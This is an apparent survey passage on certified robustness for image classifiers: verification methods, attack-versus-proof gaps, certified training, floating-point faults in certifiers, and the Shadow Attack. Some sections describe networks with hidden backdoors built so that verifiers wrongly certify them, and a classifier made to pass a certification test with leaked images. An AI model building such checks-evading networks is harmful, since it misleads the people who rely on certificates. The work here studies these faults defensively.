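Suppose a certificate covers a radius of 0.2 and the best attack succeeds at 0.6, a ratio of 3. These two measurements don't show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the proof. If the true distance is 0.5, the attack accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the proof for 2.5. If it is 0.25, the attack accounts for 2.4 and the proof for 1.25.

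Complete verification locates the true value between the lower and upper bounds. For accuracy, it either proves that an image is robust or finds a counterexample. For a radius, Brau and colleagues note that one can run a complete verifier repeatedly, halving the range of possible distances each time. If the range starts at 0.2 to 0.6, five runs narrow it to a width of 0.0125.

A small gap doesn't make a model good, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero.

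### Three proofs for one small network

A network with just two hidden units can show why proofs differ. Its inputs x and y are both 0 for the original image, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each by up to 1. The hidden units compute a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The score is 2.5 − a − b, and the prediction changes if the score becomes negative.

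Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a centre and a half-width for every unit. At each layer, it multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights, then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. This is the standard rule, as given in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Here x + y and x − y each have a half-width of 2, so they range from −2 to 2, and a and b range from 0 to 2. The lower bound on the score is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so IBP can't certify the image.

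A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 2)/2, the line that joins the ends of its graph. So a is at most (x + y + 2)/2 and b is at most (x − y + 2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels y, so a + b is at most x + 2, which is at most 3. The bound on the score improves to −0.5 because the relaxation reflects that raising y increases one unit's input and decreases the other's, but this bound is still too low for a certificate.

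A complete verifier can split the problem according to which units are on.

- If a is off, then b is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If only a is on, then a + b = x + y, which is at most 2.
- If both are on, then a + b = 2x, which is also at most 2.

The score is at least 0.5 in every case, so the image is robust. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so complete verification is slow. Practical verifiers try a relaxation first and split only where it fails. This is called branch and bound.

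The same network gives a radius ratio for each method. At attack radius r, the three lower bounds are 2.5 − 4r, 2.5 − 3r and 2.5 − 2r.

| Method | Lower bound on score at radius 1 | Certified radius | True ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | 0.833 | 1.5 |
| Complete verification | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

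A different choice of lines would not tighten the linear relaxation. The upper line and the two lower lines, 0 and z, enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU on that range, so any convex relaxation that treats the two neurons separately must allow everything this one allows. At x = 1 and y = 0, this relaxation allows a and b to be 1.5 each, although both are really 1. Excluding that point requires a constraint on both neurons together, such as a + b ≤ 2.

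Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that most fast verifiers of the time faced this limit. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible single-neuron relaxation exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This relaxation closed little of the gap between PGD and earlier verifiers. Verifiers have since passed the limit by splitting neurons into cases or by adding constraints on several neurons together.

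### Separating weak attacks from loose proofs

Complete verification of small MNIST networks has shown how much of the gap comes from each side. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and encoded such networks as mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with a yes-or-no variable for whether each undecided neuron is on.

One of their networks was small, fully connected and adversarially trained. Its accuracy under PGD attack was about 91.0%, and its exact robust accuracy on the test set was about 90.3%, so PGD overestimated its robustness by only 0.7 points.

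Another was a convolutional network that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had trained using a linear relaxation. Its accuracy under PGD was 95.9%, and the relaxation certified 94.2%. The exact robust accuracy was 95.6%, so about 0.3 points of the 1.7-point gap came from adversarial examples the attack missed and about 1.4 from the looseness of the relaxation.

Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz and colleagues used a complete verifier to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They proved that adversarial training increased this distance by a factor of 4.2 on a small MNIST network.

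These networks are tiny, so the results may not transfer to larger ones. PGD overestimated the robust accuracy of the released TRADES network for MNIST by at least 3.6 points at the larger radius of 0.3.

### Why the bounds fail on PGD- and TRADES-trained networks

Loose bounds compound from layer to layer. Suppose every unit in a layer has 100 inputs, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. If each input can vary by 0.01 either way, the interval for each output has a half-width of 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. If that interval is centred on zero, ReLU halves the half-width to 0.05, which is five times that of the inputs. After four such layers it is 6.25, which can easily exceed the difference between two class scores. There may be no single perturbation that pushes all the units to the ends of their intervals at once, but the bounds have to cover that case.

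Linear relaxations lose less precision at each layer, but they lose some at every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. PGD training does nothing to reduce the number of such neurons. It lowers the loss at the points PGD visits, but the network's provable bounds can remain very loose.

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang measured the result in 2018 on a PGD-trained MNIST network, again at a radius of 0.1. The network misclassified 9% of test images under PGD attack. A linear relaxation could not rule out errors on any test image, so the certified accuracy was 0%. A semidefinite relaxation, which is slower but constrains neurons jointly, certified 82% on the same network, so the 82-point difference came entirely from the proof method.

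The same reasoning applies to TRADES, whose robustness term also depends on points that PGD finds and includes no provable bound. Few direct verification results exist for TRADES-trained networks, and the released CIFAR-10 network is far too large for complete verification. That network, a WRN-34-10, has about 2.9 million ReLU units, and Li and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 for networks not trained to be verifiable. One could train a TRADES network below that limit and verify it completely, but the result might not hold for the larger network.

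Kaulen and colleagues trained an MNIST network with interval bounds and certified 94.00% of test images at a radius of 0.3. Attacks have reduced the released TRADES network's accuracy to 92.46% at the same radius. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the certified network is more robust on this test set, whatever future attacks find. Its natural accuracy is lower, at 98.52% compared with 99.48%.

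### Training a network for its verifier

Certified training puts the provable bound into the loss, so that gradient descent makes the network easier to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of these methods, found that the resulting networks have sparser activations and less fragmented loss surfaces. Kaulen and colleagues compared four methods.

- IBP trains on the loss computed from interval bounds, usually mixed with the ordinary loss.
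- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation called CROWN for the output, then moves towards pure intervals as training proceeds.
- SABR propagates a small box around a point found by PGD, instead of the whole permitted region.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the PGD loss.

The last two deliberately give up a sound bound during training and leave the certificates to a separate verifier.

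Kaulen and colleagues retrained one published configuration of each method on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network and certified it with CROWN, an incomplete verifier. Each gap in the table is for a single network.

| Method | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified | Gap | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 57.50% | 53.21% | 4.3 | 36.93% | 33.63% | 3.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.82% | 53.97% | 3.9 | 35.68% | 33.13% | 2.6 |
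| SABR | 64.06% | 46.29% | 17.8 | 38.77% | 34.47% | 4.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 68.76% | 50.09% | 18.7 | 38.06% | 32.33% | 5.7 |

At 2/255, the methods that use PGD produce networks with higher attacked accuracy and much larger gaps. Most of that extra gap comes from the verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network, incomplete verification certified 51.35% accuracy, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%. If the original network's attacked accuracy was close to the retrained copy's 68.76%, the remaining gap is about 5.5 points, which could come from adversarial examples that the attack missed or from images on which the verifier ran out of time.

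At 8/255, complete verification raised the original MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy by 0.8 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%. Every method has a small gap and low accuracy at this radius.

Complete verification takes a lot of computing time even for these networks, which have only seven layers. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and the ranking of the best networks did not change.

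### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Tighter bounds certify more images, but training with them often doesn't produce better networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that training methods based on intervals, the loosest of the common relaxations, currently give the best results.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues studied this paradox in 2021 and identified two properties besides tightness that matter for training. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. The second is sensitivity, which is how strongly the bound reacts to changes in the weights. Tight relaxations can do badly on both, which makes them hard to minimise with gradient descent.

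CROWN's bounds, for example, are not continuous in the weights. CROWN bounds ReLU(z) from below by the line 0 if the range of z extends further below zero than above, and by the line z otherwise. For a range from −1 to 0.99, the lower bound at z = −1 is 0. If a tiny change in the weights extends the range to 1.01, the lower bound at the same point drops to −1. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

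The paradox doesn't always occur. After Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned both methods, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for pure IBP. At 8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% compared with 34.41% for CROWN-IBP. The best CROWN-IBP runs at 2/255 kept a larger share of the linear relaxation until the end of training, while the best runs at 8/255 reduced it almost to zero.

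### The best certified accuracy today

The next table gives the best figures from 2026 for two families of deterministic methods on CIFAR-10. Interval training has the best results for ℓ∞, and Lipschitz-bounded networks have the best results for ℓ2. Neither paper reports accuracy under attack for its best network, so the last column gives that accuracy for a retrained network from the same method, if there is one. Otherwise it gives natural accuracy, which is an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

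| Norm and radius | Network | Natural | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 68.76% (similar network) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | 36.93% (similar network) |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | at most 85.0% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | at most 92.7% |

Higher figures have been reported for 8/255. De Palma and colleagues certified 35.44% with MTL-IBP in 2024, but the difference is too small to matter. Bohang Zhang and colleagues had certified 40.06% in 2021 with a different architecture, whose units compute ℓ∞ distances instead of weighted sums. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based training has stalled at this radius. *CTBENCH* had already found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks sharply when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

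Progress in ℓ2 has been much faster. The best GloRo network of 2021 had a certified accuracy of 58.4% at 36/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 73.2% without extra data and 81.7% with images from a generative model. Its networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every input. A Lipschitz certificate usually multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and this product can be too large. If one layer doubles x and halves y, and the next does the opposite, the product of the two bounds is 4, although together the layers change nothing. Orthogonal layers avoid this source of looseness because every factor is exactly 1.

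Even with no attack results, the table shows that the gap on a single LipNeXt model is at most 11.8 points without extra data and 11.0 with it. On the GloRo network, accuracy under PGD was 69.2%, so the measured gap was 10.8 points.

The gap between the best models of each kind is far larger. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best attacked accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28%, about 40 points above the IBP network's certified accuracy. Roughly 38 of those points reflect a difference between the networks rather than loose proofs, because the similar IBP network is only 36.93% accurate under attack. The RobustBench leader is also much larger and, unlike the interval-trained networks, had extra training data. A perfect verifier would barely raise the IBP network's certified accuracy, but it might greatly raise the RobustBench leader's.

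### Measured radius ratios

Some recent papers compare certified radii with the size of the perturbations that change a model's output. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) does this for smoothed regression, which averages a model's numerical outputs over noisy copies of the input. The model predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and the certificate guarantees that perturbations within the certified radius change the prediction by no more than 10 degrees.

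They used PGD to look for the smallest perturbation that breaks this limit. Over 82 images, the perturbation it found had a mean size of 3.41 times the certified radius and a median of 3.48 times. These figures leave out 18 images on which PGD found nothing up to an ℓ2 size of 5.0. The mean certified radius was 0.146, so an excluded image with a typical radius would have a ratio of at least 34. Including the 18 images would raise the mean to about 9 or more but change the median only slightly, so the median is the safer summary.

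The ratio was below 1 for two images, with a low of 0.39, so their certificates were false. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, which the stated confidence allows for, and acknowledge that their confidence intervals are only approximate for a finite sample.

Better proofs can reduce such ratios without retraining. Zhang and Frank's certificate uses the gradient of the smoothed model as well as its mean and variance. With each version at its best noise level, adding the gradient raised the mean certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210. Part of that gain may come from the different noise levels, since changing the noise also changes the smoothed model.

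*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes Lipschitz certificates by estimating how fast a network's outputs can change near one input, instead of anywhere. On MNIST, its mean certified radius was 6.14 times that from a trivial Lipschitz bound. Because both proofs are sound and apply to the same network, comparing them shows, without an attack, that the trivial bound's mean radius was too small by at least that factor.

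In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest ratios. They adjusted the weights of two language models, DistilBERT and BERT, to correct particular misclassified sentences, then computed a Lipschitz certificate for each correction. The certificates cover changes to a vector of 768 numbers inside the network, not changes to the text. The predicted label first flipped at a median of 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, and at 250 or 400 times for BERT, depending on the task.

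However, Hsu and colleagues looked for flips by trying 1,000 random perturbations at each size. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the decision boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat, 1,000 random perturbations would produce a flip only at about nine times the true distance, so even a perfect certificate would have a ratio of about 9. On that assumption, the proofs are loose by a factor of roughly 3 for DistilBERT and 30 to 45 for BERT. A gradient attack would give a better estimate.

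Part of the looseness comes from the formula. Hsu and colleagues divide the margin by 2L, where L is their Lipschitz bound, but dividing by L√2, as Brau and colleagues do, would be enough. Using 2L makes every radius 29% smaller than it needs to be.

### How much certified accuracy varies between training runs

A certificate applies to one trained network, and training again with the same code may give a very different result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. They stopped each run at 99.4% accuracy, then gave α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, five minutes to verify each of 100 test images.

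| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' natural accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the spread in certification with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, where the largest improvement was 9.85 points. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing unless researchers report confidence intervals.

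The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not control robustness, and the table covers radii where certification falls steeply. The mean drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a variation of about 0.001, or 14%, in the radius that a network can withstand. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

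Certified training is far more stable. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three seeds each and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, so they treat only differences above 0.5 points as significant. The published results for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255 range from 34.97% to 35.44%, so they are indistinguishable by that standard.

Le and Cao's counts also don't show how much of the variation comes from robustness and how much from verifiability. An image can go uncertified because the verifier found an adversarial example or because it ran out of time. Separating the two requires measuring each network's accuracy under attack as well as its certified accuracy.

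Choosing the best network on the test set adds a further bias. Kaulen and colleagues did this to match common practice in the field, selecting from 300 training runs per method. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a separate validation set. At 2/255, for every network chosen on the validation set, the test-set search had found one with a better combination of natural and certified accuracy. The 64.54% is still the correct share of test images certified for that network, but it is an optimistic estimate of certified accuracy on new images.

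## Check the program that issues the certificate

The program that computes a certificate has to round most of the numbers that the theorem treats as exact. Rounding or an ordinary programming error can make a certificate false even if the theorem is correct. On normally trained networks, researchers have found false certificates mainly where the certified radius reaches almost exactly to the decision boundary. Most or all of the certificates can be false on networks built to deceive a certifier.

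### How rounding changes a prediction

Deep-learning software usually works in single precision, a floating-point format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

Suppose a network computes the margin of an image as

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact margin is 0.5, so the prediction is right. A computer that adds from left to right in single precision loses the 1 and gets −0.5, so its prediction is wrong. If it cancels the two large numbers first, or uses double precision, which keeps 53 bits, it gets 0.5. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses similar sums to show that a network's output depends on the precision and on the order of the additions.

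Trained networks rarely contain such large terms, and a single-precision operation normally has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. But the errors add up over millions of operations. Rounding in the network can flip a prediction that exact arithmetic would preserve, and rounding in the certifier can make the radius too large.

### Ordinary networks at the edge of a certificate

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, the complete mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. They used small convolutional networks adversarially trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without changing the weights. Their search had three steps.

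1. Darken a certified test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use MIPVerify to find a permitted perturbation with almost the lowest possible margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, and keep the ones that lower the margin, until the prediction flips.

The third step works because such tiny changes make the rounding errors fluctuate irregularly. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. They found them in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four implementations.

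Jia and Rinard had adjusted every image to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so this result doesn't mean that a quarter of its certificates are false. An incomplete verifier such as CROWN has some slack in its bounds, so it can fail to certify images at that edge. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered inputs. They began with linear classifiers, whose certified ℓ2 radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. If the program has rounded the radius up, one of these may lie across the boundary.

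Rounding also affects the computed length of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. A perturbation passes the weak test if its computed length is within the computed radius. It passes the strong test only if a proved upper limit on its true length is within the radius.

| Linear classifiers | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and inputs, up to 100 dimensions | about 50% | about 5% |
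| MNIST digit pairs, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |

The rate levels off near 50% because the program rounds the radius up about as often as down. The violations can be tiny. For one MNIST image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial perturbation had a length of 333.6087764918924.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues found an adversarial example for an image, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's distance from that image. A sound verifier would never certify that radius, but a mixed-integer verifier did for 1,531 of 9,671 images on a normally trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units. These results use the weak test, so some of the false certificates may come from rounding in the measured distance.

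Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing, but these are poor evidence of a rounding fault. The 21.11% came from votes over only 100 noisy copies, and the rate at the same noise level fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. An image inside the certified radius may have a true majority only just above one half, so a vote over few copies can pick the wrong class by chance. The attack tried 1,000 perturbations per image, which gave it many chances to find such an error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to sampling error.

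### Networks built to deceive

An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding errors matter far more. Jia and Rinard built a network with one unit whose bias exactly cancels its largest possible input, so in exact arithmetic the unit outputs zero everywhere within the radius. The network compares this output with a constant of 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that the unit never turns on and certified the prediction. When the network ran, rounding pushed the unit's output above 10⁻⁷, and the prediction flipped under all five implementations. Multiplying the final scores by 10⁷ makes them look normal.

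In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by certain trigger inputs, and a complete verifier certified the networks as robust. A trigger's signal can be lost when it is added to a very large number, as the 1 was in the sum above. Szász and colleagues trace the weakness to numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. They note that sound verifiers based on propagating bounds don't have this weakness.

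Randomised smoothing has a different weakness, which Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate with a one-line classifier. For an input x and a fixed number a = 210/255, it returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic every x passes. In floating-point arithmetic, a number made by adding noise to a passes practically every time, but a number made by adding noise to 0 passes only 46% of the time, because rounding has discarded different digits. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing therefore predicts 1 at a and certifies a radius of 1.26. But it predicts 0 at the point 0, which is only 0.82 away. More votes would not help, because the estimated vote shares are right. The theorem fails because it assumes that the noisy copies follow an exact normal distribution around each point.

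Voráček and Hein applied the same trick to images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and built a classifier that recognises test images by their rounding patterns. Smoothing certified all 1,000 images they considered at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a certification test whose images had leaked.

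Their corrected procedure is sound in floating-point arithmetic and takes essentially no extra time for 8-bit images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave almost the same certificates as the standard procedure. Rounding therefore probably doesn't account for much of the 62.6% that Blum and colleagues certified for TRADES with smoothing, though only a rerun with the corrected procedure would settle it.

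### Faults in the GloRo certifier

A Lipschitz bound that is too low makes GloRo's certified radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found two bugs and a rounding fault in Leino and colleagues' GloRo implementation (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

To demonstrate one of the bugs, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without any training for robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The changes cancel, so they don't meaningfully alter the network's Lipschitz constants. But the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 13.2%.

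The bug was in the power method, which estimates the most that a layer can stretch its input. For a weight matrix M, the method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and then returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The code rescaled v after every step, adding 10⁻⁹ to its length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless at normal lengths, but when the weights are so small that the length falls well below 10⁻⁹, each rescaling leaves v much too short and the estimate is too low. In a toy network with a weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

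Even a correct power method doesn't give a sound certificate. Suppose M triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the true factor is 3. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. They approach 3 from below because M can't stretch any vector by more than the true factor. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1, which would make the certified radius three times too large. A random start will almost never be exactly (0, 1), but one close to it needs more steps to get near 3.

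The other bug was in how the code handled ties. It should have compared the predicted class with every other class, but it left out all classes that shared the top score. If all the scores were equal, the code had nothing to compare and certified the output at any radius, even though the input was on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that gradient descent can find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

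The rounding fault appeared with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of single precision. The code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and so certified every output at every radius.

All three faults occur only with unusual weights or inputs. On an MNIST network trained normally with GloRo, the original code certified 95.76% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, and a formally verified replacement certified 95.74%. The faults therefore give little reason to doubt GloRo's published results, but they make its code unsafe for judging a network from an untrusted source.

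### Certifiers with proofs

Tobler and colleagues wrote the replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. It computes with exact fractions and replaces the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the stretch factor from above. Gram iteration uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), which is never less than the stretch factor. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the stretch factor, so Gram iteration repeats this step several times, takes the Frobenius norm, and then takes the same number of square roots to undo the squaring. For the matrix in the example, the successive bounds are 3.16, 3.01 and 3.0001.

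The proof lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points on three datasets, but computing with exact fractions is slow. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that the program only handles fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% for the best unverified result.

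*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates soundness proofs for certifiers that propagate bounds through a network. A user writes the certifier's rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a tool called ProveSound uses a logic solver to check each rule for networks of any architecture. For example, (z + 2)/2 is a valid upper bound for a ReLU whose input z lies between −2 and 2. If the user wrote (z + 1)/2 instead, the bound at z = 2 would be 1.5, below the true value of 2, and the check would fail.

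ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the software that implements them. Singh and colleagues explain that the widely used libraries are too large and complex to verify directly. ProveSound could catch a wrong formula in a new certifier, but not a coding error like the extra 10⁻⁹ in GloRo.

### Certifying the network that runs

Even a certifier that makes no errors of its own may analyse a different computation from the one the deployed network performs. For example, interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, gives exactly 1 for 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1. A deployed network that adds the same three numbers in a different order can get 0, which is outside the interval.

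Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants can fail in this way for deployed networks. They also built networks with backdoors triggered by the machine instead of the input, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A unit that computes such a sum outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and this difference can switch the network's predictions. On parallel hardware, the order of the additions can also change between runs.

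In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier has enough slack to cover the network's rounding errors. On their three trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none at the standard radii in a search over 8-bit images.

Murray then altered the networks. In the MNIST network, he added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Natural accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. But the large numbers had magnified the rounding errors about a million times, and he found adversarial images for 24 of those certificates. Similar changes gave 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10,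 or 7.9% of those issued.

His own certifier allows for rounding in the network. With L as the Lipschitz bound on the gap between two class scores, it requires

computed gap > L·ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε. If L = 2, ε = 0.3, E₁ = 0.1 and E₂ = 0.15, the gap must exceed 0.85 instead of 0.6. Increasing L would not account for this error, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

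A second version runs the network again in double precision to measure the rounding error for each image, which gives smaller values of E₁ and E₂. The table shows certified accuracy for single-precision networks.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Original GloRo code | Verified, exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | The same, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
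| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss of certificates on CIFAR-10 is large because the limits on rounding error grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the radius there. Murray's search found no counterexample to any of the earlier certificates at that radius, so the loss doesn't mean that half of them were false. Allowing for rounding removes no certificates in double precision and all of them in half precision.

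Murray also cut the time needed for the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz bounds from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by using double precision and tracking its errors. He proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

Other methods can lose much more certified accuracy. DeepPoly, a linear relaxation, certified 41.26% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network at a corresponding ℓ∞ radius. When Murray accounted for single-precision rounding errors, its certified accuracy fell to 3.00%, even though his calculation undercounted those errors.

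### How to check a certifier

1. **Round outwards.** Compute the radius with intervals, report the lower end, and bound Lipschitz constants from above. This reduced Jin and colleagues' success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a substitute, because they constructed linear models with rounding errors as large as 1,000.

2. **Match the arithmetic in deployment.** State the precision, the software library and the hardware for which the certificate holds, and certify again if any of them changes. If the order of additions can vary, the certificate needs an error allowance that covers every order, as Murray's does. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as an alternative, because restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps can remove rounding differences altogether.

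3. **Attack inside the certified radii.** Run the attacks on the deployed program, and include perturbations that reach almost to the certified radius. Compare the results image by image, since a total can hide a false certificate. For smoothing, repeat the vote with many fresh noisy copies before concluding that the majority has changed.

4. **Plant counterexamples.** Give the certifier networks and inputs with known adversarial examples, such as Tobler and colleagues' rescaled layers and tied scores, Murray's cancelling biases, and Voráček and Hein's one-line classifier. It must refuse every false certificate. Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples he had found, including the 598 on altered networks. Run the certifier on ordinary networks as well and report how many images it certifies, since refusing everything would also pass.

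## Compare the claim with guaranteed defences that later failed

Some guaranteed defences have failed even though the arithmetic was correct and the code worked. In the cases below, nobody has disproved the theorem. Either the system didn't meet the theorem's conditions, or the theorem guaranteed less than people thought.

### A certificate for the wrong label

A certificate covers a ball around the image that the network receives, and an attacker may have supplied that image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploit this with a method called the Shadow Attack. They place no limit on the norm of the perturbation δ. They choose a wrong label and maximise

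S(δ) − λ_c·C(δ) − λ_tv·TV(δ) − λ_s·Dissim(δ)

S is high when the network would give the wrong label a strong certificate. For randomised smoothing, S is estimated from 400 noisy copies of the image. The other terms keep the change hard to see. C penalises shifts in the average colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The result is a smooth pattern of lightening and darkening, which people may barely notice even when its ℓ2 length is large.

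The attack fooled the smoothed classifier on every image for which it gave an answer. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, for example, their mean radius was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. Accepting only images with large radii would therefore not have stopped the attack. On ImageNet, the two means were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the mislabelled images had the smaller mean, 0.38 compared with 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save time, so a longer search might have found larger radii.

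In one ImageNet example, smoothing certified the original image at a radius of 0.13 and the mislabelled version at 0.24. Both certificates can be true only if the two images are at least 0.37 apart, because a point within both certified radii would need two different labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the image well beyond the original's certified radius.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. The table gives averages over each group of networks.

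| Networks and ℓ∞ radius | Unmodified images: right label, certified | Attacked images: wrong label, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 9 small, 2/255 | 42.45% | 46.11% |
| 8 large, 2/255 | 46.10% | 50.23% |
| 9 small, 8/255 | 27.85% | 33.06% |
| 8 large, 8/255 | 28.83% | 32.68% |

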